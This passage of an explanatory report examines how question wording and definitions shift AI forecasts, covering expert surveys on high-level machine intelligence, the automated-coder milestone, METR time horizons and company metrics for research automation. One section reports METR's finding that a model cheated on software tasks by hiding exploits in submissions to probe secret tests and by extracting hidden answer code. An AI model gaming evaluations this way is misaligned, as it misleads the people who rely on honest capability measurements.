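Construction and repair are not among the five. Respondents who forecast when AI could install the electrical wiring in a new house expected it within 17 years, earlier than HLMI. Many respondents seem to have regarded their own kind of work as the hardest to automate. They may know better than outsiders what it involves, or they may have found it easier to imagine other people's jobs being automated.

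The preprint also suggests that respondents took FAOL to require adoption, even though the question told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". "Full automation of labor" sounds like a state of the economy in which nobody has a job, so respondents may have thought of licensing laws, unions, courts and customers' trust. They were answering a 16-minute survey, but people with more time to check the definition can make the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review written for decision-makers, describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", though this may have been inferred from the late dates rather than from the question.

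Reading the question as one about adoption could make the combined date much later. Suppose 60% of the FAOL group answered exactly as the HLMI group did, and the other 40% thought machines would never take over some occupation, perhaps priest or judge. If the HLMI curve keeps its lognormal shape, the average probability reaches 50% after about 93 years, which is the actual FAOL result for 2023. But it would reach 10% after about 6 years, and the actual figure was 14. So the people who thought "never" can't account for the whole gap, and some of the others must also have given later dates than the HLMI group. There is no published figure for how many respondents read the question this way.

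The HLMI dates may also be too early, because respondents answered for "nearly every task". In 2023, separate groups who were asked about particular tasks gave a 50% chance that AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. The HLMI group gave the same chance for every task within 24 years. This suggests that the people who answered about every task weren't thinking about the hardest ones. Both forecasts could still be right, since a machine could be better than every living mathematician and fail to solve such a problem.

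The two questions differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributes. To find out, the researchers would have to change one thing at a time, for example by giving some of the FAOL group the instruction about disruption, or by asking some of them about full automation before any particular job. According to Portfolio, the researchers were still unsure after the 2024 round why the gap was so large, though they thought the differences in definition and wording might contribute.

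### The same definition in two formats

Everyone in the HLMI group read the same definition, but half gave years for fixed probabilities and half gave probabilities for fixed years. In 2023, the forecasts reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years with fixed probabilities and after 34 years with fixed years. Grace and colleagues also found later forecasts with fixed years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

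Different ideas of what HLMI means can't explain this difference, because the groups were random and the definition was identical. One possible reason is that the formats make different answers easy. With fixed years, a sceptic can simply write 2%, 5% and 10%. With fixed probabilities, they must name a year by which HLMI has a 90% chance of arriving, or type "never" into a box meant for a number. Many people would rather write a number, and that number probably implies more confidence that HLMI will arrive than they feel.

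Some respondents also misunderstood what the boxes were for. In 2023 the researchers discarded answers from 206 of 2,752 people because their probabilities fell over time, although the chance that a milestone has been reached cannot be lower at a later date. They also removed 117 answers from people who had made this mistake at least once and whose three probabilities added up to 100%, apparently because they had divided a single 100% among the three dates. The researchers could find these errors by checking the numbers, but that check would not detect a respondent who misread the definition.

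The format matters even more for FAOL. People who saw fixed years gave no probability for any date more than 50 years ahead, but the combined forecast reached 50% only after 93 years. That half of the group was therefore not asked about the period in which the 50% date falls, and their contribution to it comes from the shape of the fitted gamma curves. For HLMI, the fixed years went up to 40, so the 50% date, 24 years ahead, is well within that range. The difference between 40 and 50 began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and the researchers kept it so that the rounds would remain comparable.

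The next table compares these wording effects with the change in opinion during the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

| Comparison | Years until a 50% chance | Longer ÷ shorter |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI in 2023, fixed probabilities and fixed years | 17 and 34 | 2.0 |
| HLMI and FAOL in 2023 | 24 and 93 | 3.9 |
| HLMI in 2023 and in 2022 | 24 and 37 | 1.5 |
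| FAOL in 2023 and in 2022 | 93 and 142 | 1.5 |

Changing the answer format therefore moved the HLMI forecast more than an unusually eventful year in the field did. Changing "tasks" to "occupations", together with the accompanying questions, moved it much further. Respondents' backgrounds mattered less. In 2023, those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, while time in the field and number of citations made no significant difference.

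Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate. They gave both equal weight, which produced the 24-year figure. This is a reasonable compromise, but the result depends on the weights. The date for HLMI would have been 2040 instead of 2047 if they had used only fixed probabilities, as Müller and Bostrom did, and 2057 if they had used only fixed years.

### Smaller changes in the same questionnaire

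The researchers also used the 2023 questionnaire to project the time to human-level performance without relying on either definition. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level while they worked in it, and the researchers assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. For example, if a respondent had seen 40% of the distance covered in ten years, the whole distance would take 25 years. The median projection was 19 years, close to the direct forecast for HLMI and very far from the one for FAOL.

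This result only weakly supports the HLMI date. Each respondent considered a single area, such as speech recognition, and machines could reach human level in most areas long before they could do every task. Most respondents also said that progress had accelerated during their careers, so assuming a constant rate probably gives dates that are too late for their areas. Grace and colleagues make both points and treat the result only as a rough check.

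Answers to questions about human extinction also came out in an impossible order. The researchers asked one random group how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. They asked another group how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome. The second answer should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is one way for AI advances to cause a disaster. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the mean was 16.2% for AI advances in general and 19.4% for loss of control, and the medians were 5% and 10%. With samples of that size, a difference in means this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. In 2022 the means were 15.7% and 20.5%.

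The respondents probably judged a disaster with a stated cause more likely than a disaster in general because it was easier to imagine. Something similar may happen with HLMI, since a machine that can do any task is familiar from research papers and films, while a world in which no occupation needs people is harder to picture. That would make HLMI seem likelier even though it is the stricter event, but the survey has no direct evidence for this explanation.

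Other wording changes had little or no effect. A third group's mean estimate of the chance of extinction from AI advances within the next 100 years was 14.4%, slightly lower than the mean without a time limit, as it should be. The researchers defined AI safety research with a list of examples, which for half of the respondents included reducing bias in AI models. The two halves gave almost the same answers about how much society should prioritize the research.

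Effects can be much larger when people have little idea what number to give. In a study that Grace and colleagues cite as an extreme case, Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates to estimate existential risk from AI in different ways. Graduates who first saw examples of the odds of unlikely events gave estimates lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers may be harder to sway because they work with numbers and know the subject, but their answers about HLMI still doubled when the question format changed.

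### What the researchers claim for the method

Grace and colleagues list the wording effects as evidence against the accuracy of the predicted dates, and conclude that even the combined answer to a particular question may be a poor guide. Their respondents also disagreed widely, so most of them must be wrong. The researchers argue that AI specialists are still among the people best placed to make an educated guess. They recommend using the survey alongside other evidence, such as trends in computer hardware, economic analysis and the judgement of experienced forecasters.

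The researchers also point out that averages of many noisy guesses can be quite accurate. This holds when the errors fall in different directions and cancel out, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox. A wording effect moves a whole group in the same direction, so adding respondents doesn't remove it. The 1,714 answers to the HLMI question give a precise estimate of how people respond to that wording, and the 774 answers to the FAOL question give a fairly precise estimate of how they respond to the other.

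The people who chose to take part may also have been unusual. The researchers' invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and they later compared samples of people who had and hadn't replied. Industry researchers were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who hadn't, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive, so the survey can't have attracted mainly enthusiasts. In the 2024 round, people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, according to Portfolio, because those companies now publish less at the venues surveyed. These differences could affect the level of the forecasts, but they can't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, since the same sort of people received both questions.

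The best argument for the method is that it can show changes over time. If a question is always worded the same way, the effect of its wording may stay roughly constant, and a change in the answers then reflects a change in what researchers think. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24 and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 to 93, both drops of about 35%. From 2023 to 2024, the HLMI wait fell by a further 25% and the FAOL wait by 20%. The FAOL wait is about four times as long as the HLMI wait, but the two have shrunk by similar proportions.

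To check the 2022–2023 change, the researchers compared the averages for people who saw fixed probabilities, after discarding the most extreme answers. HLMI moved about 12 years closer (confidence interval 8 to 17) and FAOL about 38 years closer (13 to 62). They also checked whether the four venues added in 2023 caused the shift. People who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave almost the same HLMI date as the rest, and the FAOL dates differed by about six years. The format effect doesn't explain the change either, because even the 34 years from the half that saw fixed years in 2023 was shorter than the 37 years from both halves together in 2022.

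The argument is weaker for other periods and other questions. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 26 years later, though the small FAOL samples make that change unreliable. In 2023, the average 50% date for the 32 specific tasks that appeared in both rounds moved only one year earlier, and the dates for 11 of them moved later. Most of those dates were less than ten years away, so one year is a larger proportional change than it would be for HLMI or FAOL. Still, researchers who had just seen ChatGPT changed their forecasts far more for "every task" and "all occupations" than for folding laundry or writing a history essay. Some may have changed their idea of what the broad phrases required.

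## Programming and research thresholds as forecasting targets

Some forecasters now ask when machines will do the work of programmers or AI researchers, rather than when they will do "every task". A LessWrong reader suggested much the same to Kruel in 2012, but his respondents lacked the regular measurements of how well AI systems write software that forecasters have today. Forecasters can extrapolate the trend in these measurements, but they still have to decide what level of performance counts as replacing a programmer, and that decision can move a forecast by years.

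### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has largely given up the label AGI because people define it differently. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes the group's forecasting model, uses a series of milestones instead. The earliest is the automated coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a project trying to build AGI.

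A footnote gives the exact test. Take such a project as it is today, remove every human coder, and let the AI do their work on up to 5% of the project's computing power. The AI is an automated coder if the project then moves as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI. If Q(H, A) is the project's speed with human coders H and AI coders A, the condition is

Q(0, A) ≥ Q(H, 0).

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) frames the same comparison as a choice. The milestone arrives when an AGI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

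The test leaves out Q(H, A), the speed with both human engineers and AI, so an AI could pass even if engineers still added a great deal to its work and the company would keep them. The group's short description, "full automation of coding", suggests that people have nothing left to contribute, which is a much higher bar. Someone who reads only that description will probably assume the higher bar and think the forecast date is too early.

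The footnote settles several points that "human-level" left open. It sets the comparison with people who work at such a project, who are presumably much better than typical programmers. The limit on computing power acts as a cost condition, and using today's project keeps the standard from rising. An earlier milestone, the superhuman coder, was far more demanding because it required AI to match a project whose coders were all as good as its best one, each working 30 times as fast, with 30 copies of each. The December comparison used this older milestone for both models, and the new model's date came out about three to five years later. Because the target was the same, that shift reflects changes in the modelling, not the definition.

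In the discussion published by AI Futures Project, a reader of the April update still found the milestone too ambiguous. The reader wrote that no company actually faces the choice it describes, and that either option would probably put a company out of business. The reader also described a spectrum, from a company that would collapse without its engineers, to one that would suffer a big setback, to one that has already dismissed them because they weren't worth their pay. Those points could be years apart. Someone from the project conceded the weaknesses but replied that the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse.

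The footnote partly addresses this complaint, since it compares two speeds and doesn't require a company to choose. But nobody can observe either speed, because leading AI companies all use AI to write code and none has removed its human coders. The milestone is precise enough for two people to agree on what it means, but they could still disagree about whether it has happened.

Another reader proposed a milestone that accountants could check, the point at which spending on AI reaches a certain fraction of payroll. Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggest that spending can pass such a threshold long before AI can work alone. By mid-August 2026, the heaviest tenth of users in OpenAI's research organisation were each using more than $7,000 of AI output a day at list prices, or well over $1 million a year. That is more than almost any company pays a software engineer, yet OpenAI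 still relies on people to set priorities and judge results.

### From task length to a date

Since nobody can run the test directly, the AI Futures Project estimates the date from METR's time horizon. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software and research, and measures each task's length by the time skilled people need to do it. It then fits a curve of success rate against task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes 50%. METR (2026) explained in a note on the measure's limits that this is the amount of human labour the AI can replace half the time. It isn't how long the AI can work on its own, because AI systems usually finish much faster than people.

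The curve has two parameters. It can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers and equals h × (1/4)^(1/b). For example, a system with a 50% horizon of 5 hours and b = 0.8 has an 80% horizon of about 53 minutes. If its successor improves only on the longest tasks, the fitted curve might flatten to b = 0.6 while the 50% horizon rises to 6 hours. The 80% horizon would then drop to about 36 minutes, although the successor is no worse at short tasks. METR acknowledges this effect and says it has too few tasks to fit a more flexible curve.

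The length of task an AI system can complete depends a lot on how reliable it must be. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international assessment of AI safety written at about the same time, reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Both can be true of similar systems because they assume different levels of reliability. Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating, and METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths.

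The AI Futures Project extends the trend in the 80% horizon, adjusting for computing power and for AI speeding up its own development, to the length it guesses an automated coder would need. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo guessed one year, and his colleague Eli Lifland guessed 125 years. At about 2,000 working hours per year, those are 2,000 and 250,000 hours.

Lifland thinks he and Kokotajlo disagree partly because Kokotajlo expects an automated coder to need less reliability and face shorter tasks. They also count time differently when many people work in parallel. If 100 engineers spend a year on a piece of software, the task might count as one year long or 100 years long. The two forecasters work together and share a written definition, but it doesn't settle how long a task the automated coder must be able to do.

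One commenter on the December model called time horizons of both 3 years and 125 years "complete overkill" for automating enough coding that other work would become the bottleneck. Another defended the long requirement as an allowance for tacit knowledge, which is what experienced employees know about a project but never write down. METR doubts that such lengths have a settled meaning, because its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI can do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project alone, and METR has no tasks that could distinguish between the two.

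### The April 2026 revision

In the April update, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. The project gave four reasons. It had switched to a newer version of METR's test suite and added data from three new models. Both men now thought the horizon was doubling faster than every 5.5 months, with Kokotajlo estimating 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he required from 3 years to 1 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

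The project didn't publish the effect of each change, but a rough estimate is possible. Cutting the requirement from 3 years to 1 removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each makes the forecast about six months earlier. The model assumes that doublings speed up, so the true effect is probably smaller. Lifland found that raising Kokotajlo's requirement from 1 year to 125, about seven doublings, delayed the model's date by 14 months, or two months per doubling. At that rate, the cut made the forecast only about three months earlier.

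Lifland also found that a doubling time of 4.5 months instead of 4 moved Kokotajlo's date from June to October 2028. If the effect is roughly proportional, the change from 5.5 months to 4 moved the date about a year earlier. On these figures, the new requirement explains between a sixth and a third of Kokotajlo's 18-month shift, and the faster trend explains most of the rest. Lifland's own revision supports this, since his date moved at least as far and the project reported no change in his requirement.

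Definition and evidence can't be fully separated, though. Kokotajlo and Lifland saw the same data but chose different doubling times, because Lifland expected the trend to fall back somewhat towards its older pace. Opus 4.6 also changed Kokotajlo's date both by adding a point to the trend and by leading him to lower the threshold. Lowering it may be reasonable, as a system can be more useful in practice than its measured horizon suggests, but a reader who saw only the new date couldn't tell that part of the change came from the lower threshold.

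The assumed shape of the trend matters more than any of this. METR notes that changing one parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling gets, can move the model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. In December, Kokotajlo's model gave a date five years later if the horizon grew at a constant exponential rate. He preferred faster-than-exponential growth partly because he took a horizon of X to mean that you are better off hiring a person for coding tasks much longer than X and using the model for much shorter ones. A machine that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and steady doubling never reaches that. He argued that anyone who prefers steady doubling needs a different interpretation of the measure.

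METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects to this dependence on the time horizon and uses 8 parameters, compared with the AI Futures Project's 33. It also forecasts a different target, 99% automation of AI research and development (R&D), so its date of about 2032 can't be read as disagreement with Kokotajlo's 2028. An AI project could have an automated coder while people still chose the experiments.

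### Three answers for one system

Vague wording can affect even a time horizon, which comes from recorded successes and failures, because someone has to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) showed in June how much that decision matters. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software.

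METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
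| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

Each rule has a drawback. A model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if it had tried, so marking all cheating attempts as failures may understate its ability. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that carry the most information, which is why the upper limit in the second row is more than five working years.

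The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, this is about 18 months of progress, as much as Kokotajlo's median moved in April. METR regards none of the three figures as robust. It relied on its general judgement instead, concluding from other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and from the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

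METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so wording may affect the results of AI evaluations as well as surveys. The terms of the evaluation also matter because OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, though METR wrote that the review didn't change its conclusions.

Results also depend heavily on which tasks the testers choose. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades and a 90% horizon of hours or days on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. A headline could accurately cite either horizon, but neither measures how well the system does on work that is hard to check.

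### Measures from inside the companies

AI companies have begun to publish their own measures of how much research their systems do. They have data nobody else has, including every request their staff make, but they also choose what to count.

| Measure | What it counts | Who judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated research intern | Whether a system can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days | OpenAI, with an AI classifier rating task success | Reached, September 2026 |
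| Anthropic's index of AI research | The share of its AI R&D that Claude "leads" | Anthropic, using its own models as raters | 26%, August 2026 |
| Anthropic's merged code | The share of code added to its codebase that Claude wrote | Anthropic | Over 80%, May 2026 |

OpenAI's milestone is a yes-or-no threshold with a deadline. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, set the target in October 2025 for September 2026. OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had met the target. The definition has no required success rate, and "under human direction" doesn't limit how much direction the system may need. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. It wrote the definition,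 did the measuring and announced the result, so outsiders can check very little of this.

OpenAI also reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. As eWeek points out, this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many people they could replace. The total includes time agents spend on tasks they fail.

Anthropic's two measures of Claude's role in its work give very different impressions. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI R&D that Claude leads, with people still supervising, at 26%, up from under 1% in February. It put the share of its code that Claude writes at more than 80% in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The two figures don't conflict, because Claude can write most of the code on projects that people lead. But a journalist asking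 how much of Anthropic's research was automated could choose either one.

A large share of the code also doesn't imply much faster research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of merged code, and that Anthropic thought its research was significantly faster but not twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives one reason: people have to review the code, and review has become the bottleneck. Amdahl's law describes this. If coding takes a fraction f of the work and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

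1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. If coding takes 40% of a team's time, say, and AI makes it ten times faster, the team works only about 1.6 times as fast.

None of the three results can be converted into another. OpenAI's result describes the hardest kind of task a system can handle, Anthropic's index measures a share of work, and Anthropic's code figure measures a share of text. A company could pass the intern threshold with AI writing 5% of its code or 95%. If OpenAI used Anthropic's index, it might get a higher or lower figure than Anthropic does, depending on how its raters interpreted "leads".

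Asking staff directly is another option, but it has the same problems as expert surveys. Anthropic used an internal survey on model use in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report and thought the survey results were weak evidence about the level of risk because of the sample size, the granularity of the questions and the survey's framing. It also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

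### Twenty-five researchers on automating research

Kruel's respondents disagreed about what a human-level machine would be. A more recent group of interviewees gave more consistent answers about the automation of AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, meaning those with the most capable language models, and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, and the other five worked in industry or for non-profit organisations.

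The interviewers asked about AI systems able to "meaningfully contribute" to the development of frontier models, a deliberately loose definition that let respondents describe the future they expected. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. A forecast of programming skill might therefore be a poor guide to research ability, even when the forecaster thinks one leads to the other.

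Most researchers at frontier companies saw a clear route through steady improvement. Academics varied more in their views, and more of them expected obstacles that would need a conceptual breakthrough. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance.

The two groups also had different reasons for their views. Company researchers had watched progress firsthand and said their leaders encouraged talk of AI improving itself. An academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some interviewees said that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to join the companies, and sceptics added that the companies have investors to impress. The interviews can't separate these influences from real differences in knowledge.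 Of 182 people invited, 25 agreed to take part, and ten of those came through personal contacts or other participants. A single researcher developed the categories, and the team used Claude to sort people's positions for the charts.

Field and colleagues also asked what would change people's minds. One professor suggested a single system writing 10,000 lines of correct code. A researcher at a non-profit suggested an AI that could train a modest language model with almost no help, or one that made AI researchers ten times as productive. These milestones are much easier to check than "human-level intelligence", but each covers a different part of programming and research.

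A researcher at a frontier company chose a 40-hour time horizon on METR's measure as his forecasting target. It was perhaps five doublings away, and at his assumed rate of one doubling every four months, it would arrive in spring 2027. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours under METR's standard rule, which counts attempts where the model cheated as failures. It would have passed 40 hours if METR had excluded those attempts or counted them as successes. The researcher had specified an organisation, a unit and a number, but not how to score cheating, so his target was too vague to settle whether it had been reached.

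Field and colleagues asked interviewees about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from governments or developers if AI crosses them. One forecasting researcher argued, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract risk that prompted it. Forecasting targets have the same problem. People ask about programming because they care whether AI will transform research or slip out of human control. A question about a score on a set of software tasks is easier to settle, but companies can train their systems on similar tasks, and the score can then rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure. METR expects this problem to affect any benchmark that a computer can grade.

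### Six years of progress in two

Forecasters can ask about a result instead of naming a skill or a level. One pilot forecast was about the chance that six years of AI progress would be compressed into two. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress until 2030 will slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI speeds up AI research. A compression question covers an extreme case of dramatic acceleration, whatever causes it. Respondents don't have to decide which programmer a machine must match or how reliably, and those who think "human-level" is meaningless can still answer.

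Respondents have to decide what a year of progress is. Suppose they measure it by METR's time horizon, which has doubled every six to seven months over the long run. Six years of progress would then be 10 to 12 doublings, and fitting them into two years would take a doubling about every two months. With Kokotajlo's more recent figure of four months, six years would be 18 doublings, or one about every 40 days over two years. By the older standard, the recent trend already fits a little over three years of progress into two. A respondent who treats the last decade as normal should therefore give a higher probability to six years of progress in two than one who treats the last two years as normal, even if both expect the same future.

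Faster AI progress and the skills that forecasters expect to cause it can also arrive separately. An automated coder could arrive without compressing years of progress into a shorter period if experiments and human review kept research slow. Large increases in computing power or a new training method could speed up progress while people still wrote much of the code. Someone planning for rapid change would learn more from a forecast of when progress will speed up, while someone planning a career in software would learn more from a date for the automated coder.

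## How mixed readings affect medians, trends and headlines

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland give separate dates for the automated coder, and each states the task length he requires, so readers can see how much their definitions differ. Survey researchers can't show this because they don't know how each respondent read the question. They combine hundreds of dates and publish a median or an averaged curve, which journalists and reviewers then reduce to a year and a label.

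### Two sources of spread

Forecasts can be spread out because people disagree about AI or because they read the question differently. A standard result in statistics separates the two. If T is the date a respondent gives and R is how they read the question, then

Var(T) = E[Var(T | R)] + Var(E[T | R]).

Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. E[Var(T | R)] is the variance within readings. It is the variance of dates among people who read the question the same way, averaged across readings in proportion to the number of people with each reading. Var(E[T | R]) is the variance between readings. It is the variance that would remain if each person's date were replaced with the average date for their reading. Researchers who don't know R can calculate only the total variance.

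In an invented example, all 100 respondents to a survey agree that AI will do most office work by 2035 and every task by 2075. The survey asks when AI will reach "human-level intelligence". Sixty people take this to mean most office work and answer 2035, and forty take it to mean every task and answer 2075. The median is 2035, the mean is 2051, and the standard deviation is about 20 years. All of the variance (0.6 × 0.4 × 40² = 384) comes from the difference between readings, because everyone who read the question the same way gave the same date. An analyst would probably conclude that the field was deeply divided about the future of AI, even though the respondents all agreed.

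A year later, the researchers ask the same people the same question. Nobody has changed their mind about either date, but a year of news about robots has made 20 more of them think of physical work. Now 40 people answer 2035 and 60 answer 2075. The mean rises to 2059 and the median jumps to 2075, which makes the field appear 40 years more pessimistic.

Suppose forecasts within each group also varied, with a standard deviation of 10 years. The total variance would be 100 + 384 = 484, a standard deviation of 22 years, and differences in reading would still account for about four-fifths of the variance. In a real survey, the variance between readings may partly reflect disagreement about AI, since people who expect rapid progress may tend to choose the looser reading.

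The median moves so far because it depends only on the middle answers. If 51 people answered 2035 and 49 answered 2075, two of the 51 could move the median by 40 years by changing how they read the question. But if all 40 people who answered 2075 in the first survey really came to expect machines to do every task by 2040, the median would stay at 2035. The mean responds to both kinds of change, but a few enormous answers can make it useless. In the 2023 ESPAI, people asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of FAOL gave a median of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000, according to figures AI Impacts published in 2024.

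Something similar happened on a smaller scale with the ESPAI question about human extinction or a comparable loss of power. Portfolio reports that the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, so a journalist could accurately write that the typical estimate had doubled, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% until enough people move to 10%, and then jump. When the researchers combined three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 people gave at least 10%. If about 15 of them had written 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%.

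### The same example with averaged curves

The ESPAI researchers average probability curves instead of taking the median of single dates, which softens these jumps but doesn't remove them. Suppose the invented respondents answer in 2025 and give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance by the dates in the first two rows below. If w is the share of people who think of office work, the averaged curve is

F(t) = w·F₁(t) + (1 − w)·F₂(t),

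where F₁ is the curve for office work and F₂ the curve for every task. With lognormal curves through those dates, the averages come out as follows.

| Who answers | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people who think of office work | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 |
| Only people who think of every task | 2050 | 2075 | 2125 |
| 60 office work, 40 every task | 2031 | 2041 | 2097 |
| 40 office work, 60 every task | 2032 | 2055 | 2109 |

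The 50% date moves by 14 years when 20 people change their reading. The 10% date moves by only one year, because in both cases almost all of the early probability comes from people thinking of office work. The 2041 date also matches nobody's forecast, since people thinking of office work give a chance of about 82% by that year and people thinking of every task give about 2%.

The 14-year shift is close to the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI. Most of that 13-year move probably came from researchers changing their beliefs, which ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave them good reasons to do. A change in reading could have caused a move of that size, perhaps because chatbots made more people think of desk work when they read "every task". But one respondent in five would have had to change their reading within fourteen months, and the forecast dates under the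 two readings would have to be 40 years apart.

### When mixed readings matter less

When respondents split between two readings, the variance between the readings is w(1 − w)d², where w is the share using one reading and d is the gap between the average dates for each. If d is 5 years, the difference in readings alone can't produce a standard deviation of more than 2.5 years. The gap would be small for people who expect AI that can do office work to design robots and take over all other work soon afterwards. The choice of reading hardly affects their forecasts, but it matters a great deal for people who expect decades between AI doing office work and AI doing everything else.

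Trends are also more reliable if the mix of readings stays constant, which identical wording doesn't guarantee. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team has used almost identical questions in every round. But different people answer each time, and the latest AI systems may change how respondents interpret the words.

Researchers can at least track the same people over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a report on a 2019 survey, compares the answers 49 people gave that year with their answers to the 2016 ESPAI. The researchers believed they were the first to recontact respondents to an AI forecast. But 49 people is a small sample, and a respondent can read a question differently three years later.

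### One date from two questions

Analysts of ESPAI have to decide whether to combine the HLMI and FAOL answers, whose 50% dates were 69 years apart in 2023. The survey team has always published the two results separately. In a 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski treated them as two wordings of one question and combined the answers. More than twice as many people had answered the HLMI version, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give both wordings equal weight.

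He also took the median of the respondents' curves at each date instead of the average. He replaced the gamma curves, which often can't pass through all three of a respondent's points, with more flexible ones that can. The table shows his result beside those of the original method.

| Result | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
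| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski gives 2110 for FAOL where Grace and colleagues give 2116, but the difference is unimportant here. His combined 80% date is earlier than the 80% date for either question. Averaging two curves always gives a date between theirs, so this must come from using medians, which produce a steeper curve. He has very low confidence that using the median is an improvement, and chose it because it gives the same answer whether he takes the median of the probabilities or of the years. He has moderate confidence in combining the questions and high confidence in the flexible curves, which hardly changed the combined result.

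He argues for combining partly because tasks and occupations, given their definitions, are so closely related that both questions should in principle get the same forecast. He also argues that one headline date will spread whatever the researchers publish, and that two dates make it easier for people to pick the one that suits them.

To see which date people picked, Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Of the seven that reported either date, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. If each of the six had been equally likely to give HLMI or FAOL, all six would have given HLMI about one time in 64. So the preference for HLMI is probably real, even though the sample is tiny.

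It is less clear why they preferred the HLMI date. Judging by their titles, three of the six articles are about catastrophic or existential risk, and an earlier date makes that subject more urgent. But the survey's abstract gives the HLMI date first, and "high-level machine intelligence" also sounds more relevant to those articles than "full automation of labor".

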